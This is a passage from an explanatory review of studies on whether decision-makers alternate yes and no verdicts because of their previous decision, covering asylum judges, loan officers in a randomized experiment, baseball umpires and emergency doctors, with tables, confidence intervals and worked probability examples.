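| Last two decisions, older first | Change in the chance of a grant, percentage points |
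|---|---|
| deny, deny | baseline |
| grant, deny | −0.8 |
| deny, grant | −3.7 |
| grant, grant | −5.5 |

The two middle rows contain one grant each, so a quota would make the chance of a grant in the next case the same in both. But a grant in the latest case had more than four times the effect of a grant in the case before it. If order did not matter, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so this is only moderate evidence that order matters. The four rows are in the same order as the expectations in the earlier urn example. The difference between one recent grant and two in a row (3.7 against 5.5 points) could easily be due to chance, so these records do not establish that streaks have an extra effect.

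Chen and colleagues estimate that after a judge grants asylum twice in a row, the next applicant's chance of winning falls by 19 percent. They get this figure by dividing a drop of 5.5 percentage points by the overall grant rate of 29 percent. But the sample used to measure streaks excludes judges with extreme grant rates, and its grant rate is probably closer to one half. If so, a drop of about a tenth is a better estimate.

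A judge with a quota could still produce the pattern in the table if she remembered only her last decision or if her quota was daily. In this test, the latest two cases fell on the same day, but the one before them could come from the previous day. A judge who allowed herself one grant a day would react to a grant made earlier that day and ignore one made the day before.

The results on similarity make both versions less likely. A judge who counted her grants would hold back after any grant, but judges showed no sign of holding back when the previous grant was in a case of the other type (affirmative or defensive). She would have to count the two types separately, and also count by country, because judges reacted even more strongly when the previous applicant had the same nationality. These results are also evidence against the idea that judges are learning where to set a single bar.

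The gambler's fallacy, a contrast effect and a wish to look fair can all make judges alternate more when consecutive cases are similar. The court records cannot rule out the wish to look fair, because the Attorney General supervises the judges. Chen and colleagues discount it mainly because loan officers in an experiment also alternated, even though nobody would see the order of their decisions.

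### What the court records cannot settle

The court records contain the outcome of each case but not whether the applicant faced persecution. Chen and colleagues can therefore estimate how many decisions the lag effect changed, but not how many of those changes were mistakes.

The other open problem is whether strong and weak cases alternate in the queue. Chen and colleagues tested this by predicting each applicant's chance of a grant from details they could observe, namely nationality, case type, lawyer, family size and whether the case called for a written decision. After a grant, the next case was slightly stronger by this measure, whereas alternation would make it weaker. The next applicant was no more or less likely to have a lawyer, and the lawyer's success rate in other cases was about the same.

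That is somewhat reassuring, but the list omits much of what decides an asylum case, including whether the applicant's story stays consistent under cross-examination. The strength of testimony could still alternate from one case to the next.

Random assignment to judges would not rule this out by itself, because it determines who hears a case and not what comes before it. Ruling it out also depends on the first-in-first-out rule, which would fail in a court that balanced each judge's day between hard and easy cases. In *Under Pressure*, Garcia studies how courts distribute cases in practice.

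### Judges who grow more lenient as the sequence goes on

*Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* (Plonsky, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a case's place in the sequence, rather than the previous decision, is related to its outcome. The study analysed 386,109 asylum decisions by US immigration judges and 20,796 jury decisions from an eighteenth-century London criminal court. In both, later cases received more lenient decisions.

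This is the opposite of the pattern in the parole study, where decisions seemed to get harsher as a session went on. It is also hard to attribute to tiredness, because the leniency persisted across breaks and rest should have reversed it. The effect was stronger among more experienced decision-makers. *Best to Be Last* (Plonsky, Steiner and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, also reports three controlled experiments in which laypeople showed a similar pattern.

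Plonsky and colleagues explain the trend by a wish to be consistent, or at least to appear so. Decision-makers who fear being exposed as inconsistent may favor the side more likely to challenge them. In asylum court that side is plausibly the applicant, who can appeal a denial. Suppose a judge grants a borderline claim and later refuses a similar one. The second applicant has reason to complain that the judge treated like cases differently. If the judge instead refuses the first claim and grants the second, the second applicant has won and will not object. Each grant therefore makes later refusals harder to defend, but refusals don't make later grants harder to defend, so the judge's decisions drift toward yes.

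The leniency trend does not contradict the lag effect, because a judge can grant a larger share of cases later in the day and still be less likely to grant a case right after granting one. Suppose a judge hears two cases a day and grants 40 percent of the first ones. She grants 41 percent of the second ones when she granted the first, and 44.3 percent when she denied it. Overall she grants about 43 percent of second cases, so she becomes more lenient during the day, but her grant rate is still 3.3 points lower after a grant than after a denial.

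An analysis that ignored a steady rise in the grant rate would slightly underestimate alternation. If the chance of a grant rises steadily from 40 to 50 percent over six independent decisions, a regression without controls for position will show a false lag effect of about +0.3 percentage points, because neighbouring decisions early in the sequence are both more likely to be refusals. That is about a tenth of the −3.3-point effect estimated in the narrowest sample, but more than half of the −0.5-point effect in the full one. The time-of-day controls that Chen and colleagues used should remove some of this bias.

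The two explanations are harder to reconcile than the two results. If judges wanted to treat like cases alike, a grant should make the next grant more likely, especially when both applicants come from the same country. Chen and colleagues found that a grant was less likely after another grant, especially when both applicants came from the same country. Consistency might still matter over longer periods, while something else has more influence from one case to the next.

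Experience strengthens the leniency trend but weakens the lag effect, which suggests that the two have different causes. The leniency trend could even have a cause outside the judge. If stronger claims tend to come later in the sequence, approvals will rise even if the judge's standards never change. The evidence from London juries and laboratory experiments makes this less likely as a general explanation, but it does not show whether this happens in immigration court.

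### Contrast in applicants' skin tone

The earlier test for a contrast effect, which adds the strength of the previous case to the regression, gave no evidence of one among asylum judges. When the previous case was one standard deviation stronger, the current applicant's chance of asylum rose by 0.7 percentage points, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. A previous grant still lowered the chance by 3.6 points.

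In *The Relativity of Racial Perception*, an undated working paper, Chen and Nagarathinam looked instead for an effect of contrast in skin tone, which should not matter at all. They scored each nationality from 1 (lightest) to 8 (darkest) and defined contrast as the current applicant's score minus the previous applicant's, so a positive contrast means the current applicant's nationality scored darker. In 31,787 same-day cases, excluding the extreme judges, each one-point increase in contrast lowered the chance of a grant by 0.25 percentage points, a difference of 3.5 percentage points between the extremes of −7 and +7.

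As Chen and Nagarathinam expected, the skin tone of the next applicant, whom the judge had not yet seen, made no difference, and neither did the skin tone of an applicant from the previous day or of the applicants two and three cases back. Adding the previous decision to the regression barely changed the contrast estimate, so the lag effect does not seem to account for the contrast effect.

Nevertheless, the evidence that skin tone is the cause is weak. Applicants are scored by country, and the controls already include the current applicant's nationality, so nearly all the remaining variation in contrast comes from the previous applicant's nationality. Countries differ in other ways, such as how strong their nationals' claims tend to be, and the listed controls describe the current applicant, the judge and the court, but not the previous applicant. A judge could therefore be reacting to any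 feature of the previous applicant's country that correlates with skin tone.

The effect also varies by score. Applicants with a score of 7 make up 58 percent of the sample, and for them each step of contrast lowered the chance of a grant by 0.43 points. Chen and Nagarathinam estimated the effect separately for six other scores, and in four of them a darker contrast went with a higher chance of a grant. Most of those groups are small and their estimates are noisy, but if judges generally compared skin tones, the effect should go in the same direction in every group.

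Chen and Nagarathinam also give a much larger figure, an 8.96 percent lower chance for an applicant with the darkest score who follows one with the lightest. Their calculation uses only the term for how the effect of contrast grows with the applicant's own skin tone. The regression also has a separate term for contrast, which works in the other direction, and including both reduces the figure to about 4.9 percentage points. Even that is an extrapolation, since the sample has too few applicants with a score of 8 to analyse on their own.

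The estimated lag effect of −3.3 points is about thirteen times as large as the effect of one step of skin-tone contrast. The skin-tone result gives the lag effect little independent support, because both come from the same court records and Daniel Chen worked on both studies. He also worked on the study of growing leniency.

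## Loan officers: a field experiment with files in random order

Nobody knows which applicants in the asylum records deserved to win, and nobody randomized the order of the cases. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) describes an experiment with bank loan officers in India that largely avoids both problems. It tested how different ways of paying loan officers change their lending. Chen and colleagues later obtained 9,168 of the decisions, made by 188 officers, and looked for a lag effect. The original experimenters had chosen this subset before anyone tested for one.

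### The files, the sessions and the pay

The participants worked for several commercial banks and averaged about ten years of experience. They judged real applications for small-business loans of $3,000 to $10,000 without collateral, all of which an Indian lender had already processed. Each file held what the lender knew at the time, including the applicant's balance sheet and income statement, and reports of visits to the business and the home.

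A good file here means a loan that the lender made and the borrower kept repaying. A bad file means either a loan that defaulted or an application that the lender turned down. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so a "right" answer on their files only means agreeing with the lender.

In each session, an officer read six files on a computer, which showed them in random order with no time limit. Each officer could take part in up to 15 sessions. For each session, the experimenters randomly assigned each officer one of three payment schemes. The amounts below are in rupees, and the typical participant earned about 125 rupees an hour at work.

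| Scheme | Approve a good file | Approve a bad file | Reject a file | Approving pays if the chance of a good file is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Stronger | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Strongest | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% |

The last column follows from the payoffs. Under the strongest scheme, for example, approving a file with a chance p of being good earns 50p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds two thirds. Officers under this scheme started with some money, and the experimenters deducted their losses from it.

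Under flat pay, an officer who cared only about money would have approved everything. But officers approved 86 percent of good files and 72 percent of bad ones, so they did some screening for no reward. Chen and colleagues suggest that the officers cared about their reputations, because each received a document stating her overall accuracy, which her bank might ask to see. The experimenters meant flat pay to resemble the weak incentives that loan officers in India usually have.

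Across all three schemes, officers approved 78 percent of good files and 62 percent of bad ones. Their decisions were correct about 65 percent of the time, roughly the same as if they had approved every file, since about 65 percent of the files were good.

### The lag effect under each scheme

Chen and colleagues control for an officer's leniency using her approval rate in other sessions under the same scheme, because subtracting her own average would make decisions in six-file sessions falsely appear to alternate. They call an officer moderate if she approved between 30 and 70 percent of files in those other sessions. The lag effects below are in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

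| Scheme | All officers | Range | Moderate officers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −8.1 | −14.5 to −1.8 | −22.5 | −35.2 to −9.8 |
| Stronger | −0.7 | −3.3 to +2.0 | −5.3 | −9.5 to −1.0 |
| Strongest | +1.0 | −4.8 to +6.9 | −5.3 | −14.5 to +3.9 |

Chen and colleagues estimate that, when officers received flat pay, the influence of the previous decision reversed 2.6 percent of all officers' decisions and 9 percent of moderate officers' decisions. Some officers may have made little effort and approved nearly every file, which would explain part of the difference.

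Because the experimenters knew which files were good, Chen and colleagues could also compare files of the same true quality. The flat-pay estimates hardly changed, at −7.1 percentage points for all officers and −22.8 for moderate ones. Officers under flat pay were right 66 percent of the time on average. If that was also true of the moderate officers, reversing 9 percent of their decisions would raise their mistake rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

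The −22.5 estimate is the largest lag effect in the study and one of the least certain. It rests on about 280 decisions, because only 222 sessions used flat pay and moderate officers made a quarter of the decisions in those sessions. The true effect could plausibly be less than half as large.

The officers did not choose their pay schemes, so the difference between schemes is good but not overwhelming evidence that pay affects alternation. If pay made no difference, gaps this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 among all officers and 4 times in 100 among moderate ones. Penalizing bad approvals more harshly brought no visible gain over the stronger scheme, whose rewards were much milder.

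Paying for accuracy also did not raise the share of right answers, which was 66 percent under flat pay and 64 percent under each of the other schemes. Officers who could lose money by approving a bad file approved fewer bad files, but they also approved fewer good ones. The schemes differed in more than the reward for accuracy, because under flat pay each rejection cost the officer 20 rupees. An officer who wanted the money but did not want to look careless might have skimmed the files and rejected one now and then. Decisions made this way might alternate too much, as they do when people make up a sequence of coin flips.

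### Time, education and experience

Officers spent an average of 2.8 minutes on a file under flat pay, 3.7 under the stronger scheme and 3.1 under the strongest. Pooling the three schemes, Chen and colleagues found that the lag effect shrank as an officer spent longer on the current file. Their fitted line gives an effect of about −13 points for a file read for one minute, −7 for two minutes and −2 for three and a half, and reaches zero at a little under four and a half minutes.

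This fits the urn model, in which expectations matter less when the file itself is more informative. However, the officers chose how long to read. Careful officers may both read longer and alternate less, so making a hasty officer spend four minutes on each file might not have the same result. Reading time also seems to explain only part of the effect of pay. The lag effect was about 7 points weaker under the stronger scheme than under flat pay, but by the fitted line, the extra minute or so of reading accounts for only roughly 2 of those points.

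Older officers alternated less. The fitted lag effect is about −5 points at age 25 and reaches zero at about 41. It is −5.6 points for an officer with one year in banking and close to zero for one with ten years, consistent with the finding that experienced asylum judges alternate less. The effect was −2.5 points for officers without graduate education and +2.0 for those with it, though the latter estimate could be due to chance. The differences by age and reading time are clearly statistically significant, but those by experience and education are borderline.

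### Quotas and concern for applicants

Unlike asylum judges, the loan officers in the experiment had little reason to feel bad about two refusals in a row or to worry about how they would look. They knew that the bank had settled every application long ago and that their answers would not affect anyone's loan. The experimenters told them in advance that the document they would receive would report their accuracy but not their approval rate or the order of their decisions. The experimenters also set no limit on approvals.

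An officer could still have set herself a target, though the two accounts of the experiment differ on whether officers had a figure to aim for. Chen and colleagues say the experimenters told officers that about two thirds of the files in the pool were good, while Cole and colleagues say officers received no information about the ratio. Many would have guessed a similar ratio anyway, because Cole and colleagues chose the mix to match what loan officers in a pilot survey said they saw at work. Chen and colleagues reply that officers who earn more for accuracy should be more inclined to aim for a target, but those officers alternated less.

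### Four good files in every six

The main weakness of the experiment is that each session was a fixed batch, meant to contain four good files and two bad ones in random order. The next file is therefore good with probability 3/5 after a good file and 4/5 after a bad one, so an officer who made no mistakes would be 20 percentage points less likely to approve a file after an approval than after a rejection.

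These officers often made mistakes, which weakens the link between their decisions and the true quality of the files. Suppose an officer ignores the order of the files and approves 78 percent of good ones and 62 percent of bad ones. If four of the six files are good, the chances are as follows.

| | After an approval | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Previous file was good | 71.6% | 53.7% |
| Current file is good | 65.7% | 69.3% |
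| Officer approves current file | 72.5% | 73.1% |

In every 100 files, she approves 52 good ones and about 20.7 bad ones, so the first row's figure for the share of approved files that are good is 52 out of 72.7, or 71.6 percent. The second row uses the probabilities 3/5 and 4/5, which after an approval gives 0.716 × 0.6 + 0.284 × 0.8, or 65.7 percent. The third row uses her approval rates, which after an approval gives 0.657 × 0.78 + 0.343 × 0.62, or 72.5 percent.

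The design alone would thus produce a lag effect of about −0.6 points. The flat-pay approval rates of 86 and 72 percent also give −0.6, compared with the −8.1 that Chen and colleagues estimated. Their control for the quality of the current file removes this design effect anyway.

The number of good files per session varied because the bank revised its list of good loans after the experimenters had assembled the sessions. About 85 percent of sessions had four good files, and most of the rest had three. With three good files in six, the chance that the next file is good is 2/5 after a good file and 3/5 after a bad one, the same 20-point gap as with four.

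A more serious problem would arise if officers had noticed that each session held about four good files. They would then be right to expect less of the next file after approving one, because fewer good files would probably remain. The gambler's fallacy is the same expectation held when the files are independent. Controlling for the true quality of the current file would not distinguish the two, since in both cases officers would judge equally good files differently depending on what came before.

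Chen and colleagues give several reasons to think that officers had not guessed the design:

- The experimenters told them that the six files came at random from a large pool.
- Officers with more to gain from accuracy should have made more use of the pattern, yet they alternated less. True quality alternated to a broadly similar degree under all three schemes, by 13 to 20 points in the 2014 draft of Chen and colleagues.
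- Better-educated officers should have been more likely to spot it, and they also alternated less.
- Under flat pay officers approved 81 percent of files, according to the same draft, when knowing the mix should have led them to approve about 66 percent.

The last argument is weak because flat pay rewarded every approval, so an officer who knew the mix would still have had a reason to approve more. The arguments from pay and education are also incomplete. If reading a file more closely reduces the effect of a mistaken expectation, it should also reduce the effect of a correct one, so officers who had guessed the design might also have alternated less when accuracy paid better.

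The pay schemes also suggest that officers did not alternate because they had learned the mix of good and bad files. An officer who approved all six files under the stronger scheme would have earned 80 rupees in most sessions, and could have worked out from this that four were good. Under flat pay she would have earned 120 rupees whatever the mix, yet alternation was strongest under flat pay. This does not settle the matter, because some officers worked under more than one scheme and could have carried the knowledge over.

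Knowing the design would also have done little to help an officer who knew she made mistakes. A file was good 66 percent of the time after an approval and 69 percent of the time after a rejection (see the table). That small difference is hard to reconcile with a lag effect of −22.5 points, unless the officers who noticed the pattern also believed they were nearly always right.

### The order of the last two decisions

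Chen and colleagues also examined the last two decisions together in 6,112 cases. Moderate officers decided 2,092 of these. The table shows the change in the chance of approval, in percentage points, compared with after two rejections.

| Last two decisions, older first | All officers | Moderate officers |
|---|---|---|
| reject, approve | −3.2 | −8.3 |
| approve, reject | −6.9 | −9.6 |
| approve, approve | −7.5 | −16.5 |

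Among moderate officers, two approvals in a row had a clearly larger effect on the next decision than one did, which fits the gambler's fallacy. The asylum records were too noisy to establish this difference.

The two rows with a single approval do not fit Chen and colleagues' version of the urn model, in which the latest decision should count more. Among all officers, the older approval had about twice the effect of the recent one. If order made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so this evidence is about as strong as the evidence from asylum judges that the latest decision counts more. Among moderate officers, the two effects are nearly equal. Chen and colleagues point to the small sample and acknowledge that for loan officers, unlike judges and umpires, they cannot show that the latest decision matters once the number of recent approvals is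 held fixed.

For moderate officers, each recent approval lowered the chance of another by roughly 8 or 9 percentage points, regardless of order. Officers would produce this pattern if they set themselves a quota or correctly guessed the experiment's design. The gambler's fallacy could also produce it if officers imagined a single urn for the whole session. They could do so because they knew which of their six files came first, unlike a judge whose cases run on from one day to the next.

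## Baseball umpires: calls checked against pitch tracking

In the loan experiment, researchers knew which files were good, but they had only a few thousand decisions, made in fixed batches of six. Professional baseball provides millions of yes-or-no calls, and cameras track the pitches, so researchers can check whether each call was correct. The calls do not come in random order, but that matters less when every pitch can be measured.

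### What an umpire decides and what the cameras record

When a pitcher throws the ball and the batter doesn't swing, the home-plate umpire, who stands behind the catcher, decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone. This is a box above home plate, 17 inches wide, that runs from just below the batter's knees to the middle of his chest. If the ball passed through it, the umpire calls a strike, and otherwise he calls a "ball". Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him advance to first base, so a strike helps the pitcher's team. In this section, a strike counts as a yes.

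Pitches are hard to call because a typical fastball reaches the plate in about 450 milliseconds and is above it for about 10 (Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone, 2024, *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*).

Under the rules, an umpire's call should depend only on the location of the pitch. A camera system called PITCHf/x, running in every major-league stadium by 2008, measured that location, so Chen and colleagues could compare each call with the correct one.

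The data cover the 2008 to 2012 seasons. Excluding pitches the batter swung at and the first call of each inning, they include 1,536,807 calls by 127 umpires. The umpires called 31 percent of these pitches strikes and were right 87 percent of the time. The regression controls for the pitch's location to within a three-inch square, whether it was truly in the strike zone, its speed and spin, the score, and the count (the number of balls and strikes the batter has so far).

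Umpires differ little in how often they call strikes, so pooling them adds little bias. The standard deviation of their strike rates is one percentage point, which would make a called strike appear to raise the chance of another by only about 0.05 percentage points.

### How large the lag effect is

The table gives lag effects in percentage points, with 95 percent ranges calculated from the standard errors. "Uninterrupted" means the umpire called two pitches in a row, with no swing in between.

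| Sample | Calls | Lag effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 1,536,807 | −0.9 | −1.0 to −0.8 |
| Uninterrupted calls | 898,741 | −1.5 | −1.7 to −1.3 |
| Uninterrupted, current pitch borderline | 151,501 | −3.5 | −4.2 to −2.7 |
| Uninterrupted, current pitch obvious | 335,318 | −0.2 | −0.3 to −0.1 |

Across all calls, the reversal rate is about 0.4 percent, or roughly one call every two games. The effect is much smaller than among the loan officers, but the very large sample makes it far more certain.

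The regression holds the count fixed, so the estimate does not simply reflect umpires becoming stricter as strikes add up. Suppose the umpire has called one ball and one strike on a batter. Either call may have come first. The count is the same in both cases, but the umpire's latest call is different.

Chen and colleagues also looked at the previous two calls together. The figures below show how much the chance of a strike differs, in percentage points, from the chance after two balls.

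| Last two calls, older first | All calls | Uninterrupted | Uninterrupted, current pitch borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| strike, ball | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| ball, strike | −1.0 | −1.9 | −3.2 |
| strike, strike | −1.3 | −2.1 | −4.8 |

The latest call clearly counts for more than the one before it. The asylum records gave only moderate evidence of this and the loan files gave none, but here the difference is far too large to be chance. An umpire filling a quota of strikes would react equally to the situations in the first two rows. The evidence that a streak has an extra effect is weaker. Across all calls, two strikes in a row had a reliably larger effect than one, but among uninterrupted calls the difference could be chance.

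### Borderline and obvious pitches

Chen and colleagues call a pitch ambiguous if it crossed within 1.5 inches of the edge of the strike zone, and obvious if it crossed within three inches of the center or at least six inches outside the edge. Umpires were right on 60 percent of ambiguous pitches and 99 percent of obvious ones.

The effect of the previous call was about fifteen times as large on ambiguous pitches as on obvious ones, and the effect of two strikes in a row was about nine times as large. This fits the urn model, in which clear evidence overrides a mistaken expectation. Umpires make more errors of every kind on ambiguous pitches, but that alone would not make the errors tend to be the opposite of the previous call.

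The effect also extends beyond the narrow band at the edge. Nearly half of uninterrupted pitches are neither ambiguous nor obvious, and the lag effect on these is about −1.7 if the overall −1.5 is roughly the average of the three groups, weighted by size. Ambiguous pitches make up 17 percent of the sample and account for about 40 percent of the total effect.

If umpires call about half of ambiguous pitches strikes, a lag effect of −3.5 points means that the previous call reverses 1.7 percent of their decisions on these pitches. Umpires are right on 60 percent of them, so many of the reversals correct an error, and the mistake rate rises by only about 0.4 percentage points.

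### How pitchers react to the previous call

Pitchers and batters adjust to each call, so the location of the next pitch could depend on the previous call. If pitchers tended to throw outside the zone after a strike, an umpire who made no errors would appear to alternate between strikes and balls.

To test whether pitchers' reactions to the previous call could explain the alternation, Chen and colleagues replaced the umpire's call in the regression with the true location of the pitch. After a called strike, the next called pitch was slightly more likely to be a true strike and slightly closer to the center of the zone. Pitchers' reactions therefore push calls toward repetition, so any part of them that the controls miss should make the alternation look smaller than it is. The test uses only pitches the batter did not swing at, so it also captures changes in which pitches batters let pass.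 The association disappeared when Chen and colleagues added their detailed location controls.

Pitch tracking also has measurement error. Chen and colleagues describe their measurements as accurate to within a square centimeter, while Boston University cites a claimed accuracy of within one inch for data from 2008 to 2018. An error of an inch would matter a lot for a pitch 1.5 inches from the edge. But random measurement error is unrelated to the umpire's previous call, so it would blur the line between ambiguous and obvious pitches without creating alternation.

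### The make-up call objection

Fans often suspect umpires of "make-up calls", in which the umpire compensates a team for an earlier doubtful call. If these caused the alternation, it should be strongest after calls that were close and wrong. Chen and colleagues found the opposite among uninterrupted calls:

| Previous call | Lag effect, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Obvious | −1.8 |
| Ambiguous, called correctly | −1.4 |
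| Ambiguous, called wrongly | −0.8 |

The gap between right and wrong calls is weaker evidence than it looks. Umpires in these years saw the pitch-tracking results only after the game. During play they had to guess from the reactions of the players and the crowd, so they would not have realized that some of their calls were wrong. An umpire's personal strike zone may also vary from day to day. Like the drifting threshold that Gupta and Brody simulated, this variation would lead umpires to repeat calls after mistakes, which could offset some make-up calls.

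The effect was at least as strong after obvious calls as after close ones. Umpires have no reason to feel guilty about calling a strike on a pitch through the middle of the zone, and even an umpire with an unusual zone gets that call right. Make-up calls may still occur, but they cannot be the main cause. When the teams switch sides, an umpire who wanted to be even-handed would repeat his last call for the new batting team, but Chen and colleagues found no sign that umpires do so.

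The results on obvious calls fit both the contrast effect and the gambler's fallacy, because people may react more strongly to a clear-cut case under either one.

Concern for appearances has a little more support. Alternation was 18 percent stronger in the fifth of games with the largest crowds, though this could be chance. It was also slightly stronger at moments that mattered more to the result. But in the fifth of games with the smallest crowds, the lag effect was still about −1.3 points.

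### The count: a bias or a sensible guess?

Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, examined a related influence on umpires, the state of the batter's turn. They used just over a million calls made by 75 umpires from 2009 to 2011. Their baseline was pitches that could not end the turn and did not directly follow another call. They then asked how calls change in other situations for pitches that an umpire would call strikes half the time in the baseline.

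- With two strikes on the batter, he calls it a strike 31 percent of the time.
- With three balls, he calls it a strike 58 percent of the time.
- If he called a strike on the previous pitch, the chance falls by 17 points.
- If he called a ball on the previous pitch, the chance hardly changes.

Green and Daniels estimate that these biases change about 1 percent of calls. Almost once a game, a batter who should have been out on a called third strike stays at bat.

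The 17-point drop is about five times as large as the lag effect that Chen and colleagues found on ambiguous pitches. Part of the gap probably arises because many baseline pitches come at the start of a batter's turn, with no strikes, while a batter who has just taken a called strike has at least one. Green and Daniels adjusted for two strikes and for three balls but not for every count, so their estimate may include the effect of having one strike instead of none. They also measured the drop at the point where a pitch is equally likely to be called a ball or a strike, where any influence is largest.

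Green explained the pattern in Stanford Magazine as a reluctance to make a pivotal call, one that puts the batter out or sends him to first base, unless the umpire is very sure. According to the 2014 estimates, the average umpire had to be 64 percent sure of a strike to call strike three half the time, and even the least biased umpire had to be 55 percent sure.

Guy Molyneux offered another explanation in *Umpires Aren't Compassionate; They're Bayesian* (Baseball Prospectus, 2016). The called strike zone is only about two thirds as large with no balls and two strikes as with three balls and no strikes. Molyneux argued that umpires know what kind of pitch to expect. With two strikes, pitchers usually throw outside the zone and batters swing at anything close, so a pitch the batter lets go is probably a ball.

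Suppose a strike is twice as likely as a ball to give the umpire a certain impression. If half of the pitches that batters don't swing at are strikes, a pitch that gives this impression has a two-thirds chance of being a strike, and he should call it one. If only a quarter are strikes, the chance is 40 percent, and he should call a ball. The call more likely to be right therefore depends on how common strikes are, even when the impression is the same.

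The 64 percent threshold is consistent with both explanations. An umpire who expects strikes and balls equally often but must be 64 percent sure of a strike before calling one makes the same calls as an umpire who needs to be only 50 percent sure but initially expects a strike 36 percent of the time. Green and Daniels acknowledged in 2014 that one could model beliefs instead of aversions to particular mistakes, and they later moved toward Molyneux's view. In a 2017 blog post, *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires*, the statistician Andrew Gelman quoted their new conclusion that umpires have accurate expectations for each situation and combine them with what they see roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

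Using the count makes umpires more accurate overall but hurts some pitchers and batters. According to excerpts from Molyneux's article on the blog Balloon Juice, overall accuracy rises by almost 2 percentage points. But with one ball and two strikes, umpires were right on 96 percent of pitches outside the zone that the batter didn't swing at, and on only 66 percent of those inside it. Green told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that umpires face a trade-off because they get more calls right by changing the strike zone with the count, which the rules do not allow.

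This defense does not extend easily to the lag effect. Chen and colleagues hold the count fixed in their estimates, so umpires' knowledge of what pitchers throw at each count cannot produce the effect. True strikes are also slightly more common after a called strike, so an umpire who used the previous call well would repeat his calls a little more often, instead of alternating as these umpires do.

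### Accuracy improved, but some biases stayed

After the cameras arrived, umpires began receiving feedback on their calls. In 2009 Major League Baseball and the umpires' union agreed on performance incentives based on the measurements. Flannagan and colleagues studied 3,001,019 calls by 121 umpires from 2008 to 2015 to test whether umpires' biases shrank as their accuracy improved.

They modeled the chance of a called strike as

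chance of a strike = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (α − d)))

where d is the distance of the pitch from the center of the umpire's zone, α is the distance at which he is equally likely to call a ball or a strike, and β is his consistency. A low β means that he often calls pitches in the same spot differently. As β grows, his zone approaches a sharp line. A bias shows up as a change in the size of the zone from one situation to another, and an umpire can have a very sharp line in the wrong place.

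Consistency rose by about a third over the period, and the called zone moved closer to the rulebook zone. But umpires called a zone about 0.2 inches larger when the home team was pitching, and this home advantage stayed roughly constant. Among the biases related to the count, the one in full counts (three balls and two strikes) had disappeared by 2015, but most others remained. Every umpire came under the new system at about the same time, so there is no untrained group for comparison, and some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

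Flannagan and colleagues conclude that accuracy and bias are separate features of a decision, and that an employer who wants to reduce a bias must reward people for reducing it. However, paying loan officers for accuracy made them less prone to alternate between yes and no, so rewarding accuracy may reduce some biases but not others.

Flannagan and colleagues did not test whether the lag effect changed. If a mistaken expectation causes it, their model gives some reason to think it would shrink as umpires become more consistent. An expectation adds a fixed amount to β × (α − d), which moves the called edge by that amount divided by β. Raising β, the umpire's consistency, by a third would reduce a shift of 0.20 inches to 0.15. Chen and colleagues compared umpires with one another and found that when an umpire's accuracy in other games was one standard deviation higher, his lag effect was about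 a quarter weaker. That comparison does not show that training an umpire would have the same result.

### Overturned calls under the 2026 challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced the Automated Ball-Strike system in the 2026 season. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call by tapping his helmet or cap. Camera tracking then determines the call, and the stadium sees the result. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. For these rulings, the zone runs from 27 to 53.5 percent of the batter's height, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, the league's data page.

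Blum (2026) reported in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* that catchers were much better than batters at choosing which calls to challenge. Players made 10,557 challenges, about four per game, and 5,686 succeeded, according to KSL's version of the story. Players challenge only the few calls they doubt, so this success rate is not the umpires' overall error rate.

In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what umpires do after a challenge overturns one of their calls. They combined more than 4 million calls since 2015 with 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season up to late August. For each challenge, they compared the umpire's calls near the same edge of the zone before and after it in the same game. They also compared overturned calls with upheld ones. In both cases a player had challenged the call and cameras had checked it,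 but the umpire learned he had been wrong only if the call was overturned.

After an overturned call, umpires temporarily adjusted their calls near that edge of the strike zone, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. The comparison is not randomized, since the circumstances in which players challenge may differ when the umpire is wrong. The strike zone also had a new definition that season, so it is hard to attribute wider changes to the challenges. Lee and colleagues found that the called zone moved toward the automated one more than expected from the earlier trend, while consistency followed its existing trend. Calls still varied with the count.

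An umpire's adjustment after an overturned call differs from the lag effect, although the two could look alike in a plain record of calls. Suppose an umpire calls a strike, the cameras change it to a ball, and he then becomes stricter at that edge. If he calls the next pitch there a ball, he has reversed his own call but repeated the final ruling. He has good reason to change, because he has just learned where the edge is. He also has nothing to make up for, because the batter has already received the right ruling. Official records for 2026 list the final ruling, so Lee and colleagues first had to restore the umpires' original calls, and anyone who looks for a lag effect in these seasons will have to do the same.

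## Doctors, sentencing judges and scoring panels: records from other professions

Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires say yes a little less often after a yes, but Jin and colleagues found that emergency doctors are more likely to admit a patient to hospital if they have just admitted the previous one. This correlation is stronger when the two patients are alike, when the current patient's condition is more uncertain, and when the doctor is tired or inexperienced.

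### Emergency doctors who repeat their last decision

Patients arrive at an emergency department without appointments, and the hospital sets the doctors' shifts in advance. For a given hour, weekday and month, each doctor therefore sees a nearly random set of patients in a nearly random order. The doctors also have no financial reason to admit or discharge anyone.

In their early slides, Jin and colleagues describe their basic regression of each decision on the previous one, which controls for the patient's age, sex, race, diagnostic category, urgency and time of arrival. They also compare each doctor's decisions only with that doctor's other decisions. This method pushes estimates toward alternation, so it cannot have produced the repetition.

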